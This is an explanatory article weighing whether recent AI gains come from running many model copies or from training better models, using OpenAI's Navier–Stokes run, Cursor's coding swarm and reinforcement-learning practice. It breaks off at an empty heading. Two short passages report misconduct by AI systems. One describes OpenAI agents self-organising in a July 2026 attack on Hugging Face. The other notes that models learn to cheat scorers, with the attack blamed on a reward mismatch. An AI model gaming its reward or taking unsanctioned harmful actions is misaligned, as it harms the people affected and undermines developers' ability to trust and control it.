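# Do AI capability gains now come from running more copies of a model or from training better models?

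## What counts as a gain from copies and what counts as a gain from the model

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and writes text in reply. The laboratories that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can get better results by training a better model or by running more copies of an existing model on the same task. Since 2025 they have done both at once, and the number of copies has become very large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 copies working together on one mathematics problem. People disagree about whether recent progress has come mostly from the extra copies (the copies view) or from better models (the training view).

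The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about how to classify gains. Some gains require both a better model and more copies, and can be attributed to either.

### One task, from training to teamwork

A model is a network of simple computing units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and training adjusts them. After training, the weights are a file that a company can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running instance is a copy. Copies of the same model have identical weights, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. They differ only in the text they are processing and in the randomness used to pick each next word.

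The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses trip planning to explain what a model does when someone uses it, and the example can be extended to the other stages. Suppose a family of four wants to spend ten days traveling through Italy by train on a fixed budget.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model also learns geography, rough prices and how itineraries are usually structured. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer requests. Given the family's question, it might write another question in the same style.

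Post-training is all the training after that. Developers may fine-tune the model on worked examples, such as trip requests paired with good itineraries. They may also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the Italian trip, a scoring program could check that every connection exists and that the total stays within budget. Developers use this kind of RL for mathematics and code, where a machine can often check the answer.

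Then the family puts its question to the finished model. Running the model to answer it is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute. A convenient measure is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes. A user can use more inference compute serially, by having one copy write a longer chain of thought in which it tries a route through Bologna, finds that the hotel costs too much and starts again. The user can also use more in parallel, by having fifty copies each draft an itinerary and a verifier pick the best. A verifier is anything that sorts good attempts from bad, such as a test program or another model.

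An agent is a copy that works on a task over many steps and uses tools. To plan a holiday, it might use a browser to read timetables and a calculator to add up fares. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, keeps notes between steps and passes messages. Several agents make a team when they divide the work or talk to each other. For example, one handles the trains, another handles the hotels, and a coordinator sends both back to work after finding that the cheap hotel in Siena is an hour from the station. If fifty agents each plan the whole holiday without communicating, they are independent attempts.

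### Three inputs to performance

Without the detail, performance on a given task depends on three inputs:

P = f(M, N, T)

Here M is the model, N the number of copies and T the number of tokens each copy uses. Pretraining and post-training change M, while longer thinking raises T. Inference cost grows with N × T, so a fair test of many copies against one copy that thinks for longer is an equal-budget comparison, in which both get the same total number of tokens or dollars.

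The formula leaves out how the copies work together, which matters a good deal. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent system by its set of agents, the environment they share, the pattern of communication between them and the policy that directs them. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, varying the model and the form of coordination while keeping prompts, tools and computing budget the same. Compared with a single agent, the results ranged from an 80.8% relative improvement on financial analysis with a central coordinator to a 70.0% loss on sequential planning with agents that worked independently. Under a fixed budget, more agents means fewer tokens for each, which partly explains the losses. The effect of N therefore depends on the model, budget, task and form of coordination.

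Loose wording often makes it unclear which input changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training. Both camps could cite that finding, because post-training changes M, while extra computation at the time of use may increase N or T. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper about regulating AI at the point of use, groups repeated sampling, longer chains of thought and larger ensembles as inference scaling. This grouping is sensible for a regulator who counts computation, but it merges N with T. The copies view is a claim about N, so an improvement that comes from one copy thinking for longer is not evidence for it. Such an improvement supports the training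 view only to the extent that training taught the model to use the extra time.

### Copies that serve users and copies that build models

The copies in the example work for the family, but copies can also work for the laboratory and produce the next model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes inference compute used for external deployment from inference compute used in a laboratory's own training programme, and he expects quite different consequences from each. Rapid growth in deployment would, among other things, reduce the impact of the first human-level models, presumably because each would cost so much to run. Growth inside training could amount to a form of self-improvement through iterated distillation and amplification. In this process, a model uses a lot of compute on hard problems, developers train a new model to give equally good answers with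 less compute, and the cycle repeats with the new model.

Copies also work in the laboratory as researchers, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. In both cases the gain reaches the user as new weights, so it counts as a change in M. A family that runs a single copy of the new model gets the benefit, even though a large N at an earlier stage helped to produce it. Someone could therefore consistently believe that laboratories make progress by running more copies and that this year's product beats last year's because of better training. The two claims need different evidence, because a test of whether a team outscores a single agent on users' tasks provides little evidence about whether ten thousand agents in a laboratory would produce a better successor.

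### Speed and reach

Suppose one agent needs ten hours to compare every rail route in Italy. Ten agents that split the routes evenly need one hour, so they produce the same itinerary nine hours earlier, which is a gain in speed. A system's reach is the set of results it can obtain given unlimited time. If the best plan depends on a seasonal ferry and no copy of the model would ever look for ferries, adding hours or copies won't help, but a model with better judgement might find the plan in a minute.

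Luck makes this distinction harder to see. Suppose a copy thinks of the ferry once in a thousand attempts. If a thousand copies try at the same moment, there is about a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and to the family this looks like a new ability. But one copy that started afresh a thousand times would have had the same chance, so by the definition above the gain is still one of speed. Deadlines have a similar effect. If a benchmark stops after an hour, working faster can raise the score, and a reader who sees only the score may mistake a gain in speed for a gain in reach.

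The case for parallel agents often rests on speed. Andrew Ng's letter *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* presents them as another direction for scaling, after training data, training compute and test-time (inference) compute. He argues that reasoning models make users wait because they write tokens one after another, whereas parallel agents can use many more tokens in about the same time. He adds that dividing a complex task among agents is hard, much as it is for a manager dividing a software project among engineers.

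The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that break into parts, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The two differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the other. For language models, this corresponds to the laboratory role of copies, in which a crowd of agents that cannot solve a problem might still build a model that can. Whether they would do so within a useful time is an empirical question.

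### Where copies fall among the non-model gains

The most careful recent attempt to sort these gains comes from a paper on regulation. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, worry that safety tests before a model's release miss whatever people add to it later. They call the additions non-model gains, meaning improvements that do not stem from pretraining or standard post-training, and they divide them by source:

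- Inference gain comes from more computation at the time of use. The family lets the model think longer, or asks for fifty itineraries where it had asked for one.
- Systems gain comes from what someone builds around the model or adds for a special purpose: tools, elaborate prompts, multi-agent scaffolds, fine-tuning for a narrow use. The browser and the division into train agent and hotel agent belong here.
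- Asset gain comes from something the developer did not have. A railway's unpublished calendar of track closures would do for the Italian trip; the paper has classified data and government expertise in mind.

Goemans and colleagues add some sources of gains that may matter more later, such as robot bodies and models that keep learning while in use. They also mention diffusion, the joint effect of very many AI systems acting in the same economy. Diffusion also depends on the number of systems, though nobody assembles them for a task.

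Gains from extra copies have no category of their own. Independent attempts count as inference gain, while a team's gain is part inference gain, from its computation, and part systems gain, from its organisation. The paper's example of a cyber agent combines the two in the same way, since the scaffold helps it recognise vulnerabilities and extra computation lets it scan many databases and try many exploits. Non-model gains also include much more than gains from copies, so a large non-model gain may involve no extra copies. Google's Big Sleep, which the paper presents as the first agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw, got its systems gain from tools such as a code browser and a debugger. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

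The boundary is less firm when training teaches a model to work with copies of itself. A laboratory might use reinforcement learning to teach a model to hand out subtasks to its copies and combine their answers. This skill comes from post-training and is stored in the weights, so it is a model gain, but it brings no benefit until someone runs several copies. The classification also depends on whether the training is standard. The same fine-tuning is a systems gain when an outside firm adds it for one product and a model gain once every laboratory does it routinely. Training also changes how much a model gains from longer thinking. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference compute did not help earlier models very much, and that reinforcement learning made later ones better able to use it.

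They also discuss the objection that the base model remains the real constraint, since most of the impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, ran on models at or near the frontier. They answer that cheap additions still let more people do dangerous things, even if the best model sets the limit on what can be done. That is a good answer for a regulator, but it means they largely concede that better models raised the limit.

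*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) offers a way to measure training and copies on one scale. It sorts enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, choice among candidate solutions, and data. Copies appear under scaffolding, which directs the flow of information between them, and under solution choice. The paper then converts each enhancement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. For example, letting a verifier choose among 100 candidate solutions was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on one mathematics benchmark, but it used about 200 times the usual inference compute. These figures come from other people's experiments on models that are now old, and the gains were often narrow, while gains from more training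 tend to be general. The paper also leaves open how the gains change as training compute grows, which one would need to know to compare a team of copies of an old model with a team of copies of a new one.

### Dividing a joint gain

An invented example shows why. Take a benchmark with scores from 0 to 100.

| | One copy | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 50 | 75 |

A laboratory that goes from one copy of the old model to a team of copies of the new one gains 55 points. With a single copy, changing from the old model to the new one adds 30 points, so if the model is counted first, the remaining 25 are attributed to the team. Running a team of the old model instead of a single copy adds 10 points, so if the copies are counted first, the remaining 45 are attributed to the model. The two changes made separately add a total of 40 points. The other 15 appear only when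 the changes are combined, and they are attributed to whichever change is counted second.

One can average the two orders, which splits the disputed 15 points equally and gives the model 37.5 points and the copies 17.5. The model has the larger share in either order here, but with other scores the main cause can depend on which is counted first. Suppose the new team scores 85, so that the total gain is 65 points. If the model is counted first, it gets 30 points and the copies get 35, so the copies are the main cause. If the model is counted second, it gets 55 points and is the main cause.

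It is also unsettled whether a better model makes extra copies more or less useful. Goemans and colleagues suggest that complex systems of agents can show increasing returns with a more competent base model, as in the table. Kim and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their equal-budget tests, where extra agents brought negative returns once a single agent exceeded 45% accuracy. In that case, adding copies and improving the model together yield less than the sum of their separate effects, and each change looks bigger when it comes first.

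Researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to divide earlier progress between better algorithms and larger computers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) considers three inputs: algorithms, compute and data. Like M, N and T, these can be swapped in six orders, and the paper averages over all six, a method economists call the Shapley value. The shares still depend heavily on which two systems one compares. Algorithms account for 70.6% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, two well-known image classifiers, but 24.9% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L. The results hardly changed when the paper measured accuracy in log-odds, which stretch the distances near 0 and 100%. The scale also makes little difference in the table above, where the model's average share is 68% in points and 67% in log-odds.

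*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the method to text. It attributes to better algorithms about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, and about 19% of the improvement from the same 2012 network to GPT-3. The paper warns that an innovation may help a lot at one scale of computing and little at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, come from two changes whose value depends on scale: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from bigger computing budgets. Similarly, gains attributed to running more copies could turn out to depend on models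 that only recent training made possible.

Averaging is a fair convention when there is no reason to prefer one order, but often there is. A company that owns the new model and is deciding whether to pay for a team of copies cares about the 25-point gain, while a rival with plenty of chips but only the old model can hope for 10 points. Each figure needs at least two cells of the table, and a full division of the credit needs all four. OpenAI's announcement of the Navier–Stokes run doesn't provide enough results for that division, because it gives none for one agent working alone. OpenAI also moved its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through the run.

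## The case that running more copies drives the gains

The Navier–Stokes run is the most striking evidence for the copies view. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that, under these equations, the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Whether blowups can happen had been an open question for about 90 years, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

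### How the run worked

According to OpenAI's announcement, the effort began on 1 September, after researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. It assigned groups of agents running on that model to every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others looked for a blowup.

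The agents solved one of the easier problems first. Nearly 100 of them worked together for about 50 hours and found a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

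The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages.

That comes to 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second for 88 hours. At that pace, one agent would need about 100 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Each agent also sent about 270 messages, roughly one every 20 minutes. It wrote some 48,000 tokens per message, so most of its tokens went to its own work rather than to conversation. These averages are rough because the totals may include groups that worked on the problem and failed.

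The strongest form of the copies view depends on the 100 years that one agent would need to match the team's result. Nobody will wait that long, so for practical purposes only the team can reach it. On this view, once the speedup is large enough, it no longer matters whether more copies make new results possible or only produce the same results sooner.

However, the calculation assumes that a single agent would have to write everything the team wrote. Agents in a team repeat each other's work and follow separate dead ends. Economists allow for this by assuming that N workers finish a job N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if no work is wasted and smaller otherwise. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same range held for 10,000 agents, which nobody has shown, one agent would have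 needed between one and six years. That is still too long for most purposes, but a laboratory would probably release several better models in that time.

### Whether the proof is right, and whose ideas it uses

The proof has passed a computer check, but mathematicians have not finished reviewing it. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. To qualify for the institute's prize, a proof must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. Its proof concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force, which the official problem allows. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a blowup with no outside force, but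 they have not yet released a data file that others need to check it.

The computer check also covers less than it seems to. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof with the Lean version and found differences. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different argument. The three accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check does not verify it.

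Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the mismatch as unlikely to be fatal and reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, GPT-6 Astra may have worked out part of the checked proof while translating, which would mean the 10,000 agents contributed less to it.

Human ideas also contributed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's solution relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which stacks infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers so that the combination blows up. Their own results needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize rules, and the remaining task was to make it smooth. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that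 OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

A dispute over more recent work remains open. Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but collaborated with him in his spare time, had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve related problems. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI drew on drafts that the pair kept in Codex. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of this work before it was released, and it acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with an outside force came first. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was possible but unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times also reports a firmer denial from the company, which said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced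 the system.

The run therefore had inputs besides the model, the number of agents and the tokens. The agents could read a promising human strategy, and OpenAI's staff chose where to send them and which ideas to pass on.

### How much the proponents claim

Few named people claim that running more copies accounts for most of the recent gains. Andrew Ng makes the moderate claim that parallel agents are one more way to scale, though in *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* he also expects the number that can usefully work together to become very high. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, takes a similar position. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen because each worked alone, without the cooperation that human civilisation depends on.

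Brown has since given much the same reason as Ng for using teams: they shorten the wait for an answer. In InfoQ's *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* (2026), a Chinese article based on his conversation with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he adds that a team is somewhat less efficient than one agent because no single agent holds all the context.

A bolder claim is that teams follow a new scaling law, a regular relationship that lets developers predict how much performance will rise as they add more of an input such as training data. Understanding AI suggests that teams "may amount to" a new scaling law and reports that OpenAI researchers and outsiders on social media have used the phrase. It compares this with 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model showed that using more computation to reason for longer could improve answers. Dividing a task among agents might also get around the limit on how much text one copy can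 take in at once.

It is too early to call the gains from running more agents a law, because a law needs measurements over a wide range. In the InfoQ interview, Brown says that OpenAI's published curves stop at about 16 agents, and he calls the run with 10,000 agents a single data point.

The claim that copies explain most of the gain appears only in informal commentary. Some commenters on programmers' forums argue that the labs' main advance has been running the same models many times. If a model is right more than half the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from many runs will usually be right. Others expect teams of copies to improve faster than single models, because a better model is better at planning work for its copies and catching their mistakes. Both arguments are reasonable, but the commenters don't measure how much of the recent progress either one explains.

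### Teams on sale

Companies now sell teams of agents to the public, which proponents can cite as a sign that the method works outside a laboratory. GPT-5.6 offered an optional Ultra mode that used four agents by default. OpenAI later introduced Dots, agents that run around the clock, at its DevDay conference on 29 September 2026. According to InfoQ, a personal Dot can hand coding work to Codex, while specialist Dots handle particular duties in a business. OpenAI also opened its multi-agent controls to outside developers and said that several Dots would eventually work as a team.

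The makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, sold such a product before OpenAI did. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted early in the year that the model came with a "self-directed agent swarm".

How agents cooperate has also changed. In most earlier systems, a coordinator split up the task and collected the results, and the agents below it couldn't talk to one another. An agent with unclear instructions had to guess or stop and ask the coordinator. Brown says that OpenAI instead gives agents a few basic tools, chiefly the ability to send a message straight into another agent's context, and trains them to cooperate. Hierarchies then form without anyone designing them. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI agents organised themselves without being told to. The evaluation group METR counted about 1,200 of them.

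This makes very large teams more plausible, since nobody has to plan how 10,000 agents should be organised. But the ability to work together comes from training. Brown says that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents distracted them.

### Cursor's coding swarm

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had a team of AI agents try to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Lin describes the attempt in Cursor's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Planner agents divided the job into pieces and wrote no code, while each worker agent wrote the code for one piece. Cursor then measured how many of the queries in a large test suite the new database answered correctly.

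It compared an old version of its swarm with a new one, using the same models and the same time limit. After four hours the new swarm's scores ranged from 73% to 85%, depending on the models, and the old swarm's from 11% to 77%. Every configuration of the new swarm later reached 100%. The costs varied much more than the quality:

| Planner | Worker | Cost of the new swarm's run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
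| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own, cheaper model. Workers produced at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so giving their work to a cheap model saved a lot of money. The number of tokens also affected the cost. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports 14.7 billion tokens for the GPT-5.5 run and 2.6 billion for the cheapest run.

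This supports part of the view that more copies drive the gains. If cheap copies can do most of the work as well as the best model, a laboratory can get further by running many of them than by using the best model throughout. However, a strong model did the planning in every run Lin reports, so the runs don't test his argument that a few decisions, such as how to divide the job, require one.

The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of the number of copies, because it changed how the team was organised and kept the models fixed. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm saved 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one, but its agents mostly interfered with each other's work. They ran into more than 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor paused the run, while the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The new swarm did better partly because planners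 recorded their decisions in shared documents and a neutral agent settled conflicts.

Lin suspects that the swarm's advantage comes less from working in parallel than from keeping each agent's context small. A single agent has to keep the overall plan in context while it works on details, and tends to lose track of one or the other. If so, a modest-sized team should already get much of the benefit. Cursor didn't report a graded comparison with a single agent, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own to compare costs, which were $5,153 and $20,057, but checked the quality of those runs only informally.

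### What laboratories spend and what users spend

The best-known results took far more computation than most people ever use. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million at that price, although OpenAI's internal costs are unknown.

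Other projects have cost less but were still larger than ordinary use. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens searching for cryptographic weaknesses. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. They wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. By contrast, The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of the agents businesses were using took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

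A proponent of the copies view can argue that people compare a laboratory's million-dollar run with their own ten-step tasks and mistake a difference in spending for a difference in models. This is partly right, but usually both the spending and the model differ, as with the Navier–Stokes model, which nobody outside OpenAI could have bought.

Some impressive results have also been cheap. Willison reports that OpenAI claims an internal version of Astra solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. He adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

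### The argument and its weak premise

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the most impressive recent results used far more tokens than one agent could write in a reasonable time.
2. Many copies can write that many tokens within days.
3. Models now cooperate well enough for large teams to do useful work.
4. Without so many copies, or with an older model and just as many copies, the results would have shown that the copies made most of the difference.

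The conclusion is that running more copies accounts for most of the recent gains. The first two premises are well supported for the Navier–Stokes run, and the third has reasonable support from that run and Cursor's. The fourth is the weakest because nobody has reported the experiments it describes, and an impressive result from many copies doesn't show what fewer copies or an older model would have achieved.

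Evidence from smaller efforts gives some reason for doubt. According to Understanding AI, Brown has said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well on Navier–Stokes, and that OpenAI hasn't tested this because such runs are so expensive. The Euler result needed only about 100 agents for 50 hours. At the same pace, one agent could have written as much in about seven months.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This shows that the company could get a great deal of new mathematics without a team of agents, though it doesn't show that one agent could have solved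 Navier–Stokes, which is a different problem.

There is less evidence about older models. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force by 22 August, six days before OpenAI began training its new model. Earlier models could therefore get close to the problem with expert help, but Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster as saying that progress had been slow for most of the year. It is unknown whether 10,000 copies of one of those models could have replaced the experts or the better model. Brown has more reason than most to promote teams of agents, but gives them less than a tenth of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result.

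## The case that training better models drives the gains

Brown gave that estimate in September 2026, in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published nine days after OpenAI announced the proof. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. He mainly credited the very powerful general model OpenAI had trained. According to InfoQ's translation, he added that teams of agents get more attention than their contribution deserves because they are new and eye-catching.

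### How far Brown's estimate can be trusted

In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) introduces his guest as a founding contributor to o1 and OpenAI's other reasoning models who now works on multi-agent systems. Brown's current job gives him a reason to praise these systems, which makes his modest claims about them more credible. But he also has a reason to credit better models, because he helped create the line of models he credits and his employer sells access to models. OpenAI also has an unreleased model that rivals can't run, even if they have enough chips to run 10,000 copies of another model.

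Brown's 10% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, because OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with one agent or with 1,000. It is also unclear what the figure covers. In the longer passage that InfoQ translates, Brown says that OpenAI could keep the model running for a long time and let it think in parallel, then returns to the strength of the model. He may be using "multi-agent" to mean only the messages and the division of labour, in which case part of the benefit of running 10,000 copies may fall outside the 10%. His claim is much stronger if the term covers everything OpenAI gained by running more than one copy.

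The stronger claim is most plausible if teams of agents mainly save time. Brown says that on some benchmarks four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost. If the same holds for harder problems, one copy would have found the proof eventually, and the other 9,999 only helped find it sooner.

Some circumstantial evidence supports him. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and gives a "step change" in its performance as one reason for attempting the Millennium problems. The company had been training this model for only four days when the effort began. That is too short for pretraining, so it was probably a stage of post-training, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are better evidence, because a single agent produced nearly all of them.

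The timing of the proof is harder to interpret. A Chinese article on the interview by 许, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, reports that Brown had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in about 2028. He based this on the time a human mathematician needs for the hardest problems that models can solve, which had grown about tenfold a year:

| Type of problem | Human time |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 5 seconds |
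| MATH (a benchmark of harder problems) | 1 minute |
| AIME (an American competition) | 10 minutes |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold-medal level | 100 minutes |

By his estimate, the proof therefore came about two years early. Either an unusually good model or an unusually large team could explain that, and OpenAI introduced both in the same week.

### How reinforcement learning improves a model

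The broader argument for the training view, which doesn't depend on Navier–Stokes, is that RL has made each copy much more capable at work such as programming. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how this training works in practice. Kourabi and Dylan Patel write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries.

For a programming task, the process has four steps:

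1. Developers build an environment, which contains a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. Here it might be a copy of a real software project with a bug in it, plus a set of tests.
2. The model attempts the task many times. In each attempt it can read files, edit code and run programs.
3. A verifier scores every attempt, for example by giving 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
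4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts and less likely to act as it did in the failures.

A common way to do the last step is to compare each attempt with the average for the same task. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score of the group. Suppose two out of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The algorithm then makes every token in the successful attempts a little more probable, including the useless ones, and every token in the failures a little less so. Over many thousands of tasks, the accidents tend to cancel out and the habits that lead to success remain.

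If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Difficult tasks therefore need more attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a 92% chance in 256. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories such as Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 environments at once. So RL also involves running many copies of a model, but the resulting improvement is stored in its weights.

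Researchers disagree about how much of this benefit comes from the model gaining new abilities and how much comes from it succeeding more reliably at things it could already do occasionally. Either way, a single attempt becomes more likely to succeed.

### What developers change

This work includes choosing the tasks, deciding what to reward, building the environments and teaching the model to use tools. Each takes a lot of labour, so calling the work "tweaking" understates it.

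RL tasks are scarce because RL, unlike pretraining, can't simply use text from the internet. One public collection, SWE-rebench, started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 software projects. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, every failing test passed afterwards and the fix broke nothing else. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks. Developers can also make tasks by planting bugs in working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

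To train models for office work, companies build imitations of websites and of programs such as Slack and Salesforce. In these, a model learns to click, type and handle requests that change halfway through a job. An imitation of one website often costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Doctors, lawyers and other specialists write the tasks and marking schemes for work that no program can check.

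The reward matters because the model learns whatever behavior earns it, including cheating that the scorer misses. Brown attributes the July attack on Hugging Face to such a mismatch between what OpenAI wanted and what its training had rewarded. More RL is therefore not automatically better, and successive versions of a model differ partly in the quality of the scoring used to train them.

Developers often improve the scaffold at the same time, which makes the effect of training harder to isolate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model received targeted training for professional environments and completes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. But OpenAI also updated the software that runs the model on a computer, so the speedup reflects both changes.

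### Eighteen months on one base model

Kourabi and Patel's most important claim is that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, about 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's leading models came without a new round of pretraining. They attribute the improvement to post-training and more RL compute "alone".

This would be close to a natural experiment, because pretraining stays fixed while the products improve. However, Kourabi and Patel don't say how they know about the shared base. The claim also suits their thesis, argued since June 2025, that RL was the critical path to better models. There is little independent support for it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in a footnote how much computation went into o1. Epoch calls the estimate speculative,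 and it isn't evidence of a shared base because it assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

Other evidence is consistent with the claim that GPT-5 shares a base model with GPT-4o but doesn't establish it. This includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding on post-training and Epoch AI's observation, in a separate post about software progress, that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Both could be true even if the two models have different bases.

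Even if the claim is true, "alone" overstates it, because the reasoning models also write thousands of tokens before they answer. Users got a better-trained model and more thinking per question at the same time. Kourabi and Patel themselves mention another complication, mid-training, which is a stage between pretraining and the final RL. OpenAI feeds data from its various projects back into this stage, so two models could start from the same base and still differ in much of their broad training.

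The shared base is still a problem for the view that running more copies explains most of the progress. One copy of GPT-5 was better than one copy of GPT-4o, even if part of that advantage came from longer thinking.

### What pretraining still contributes

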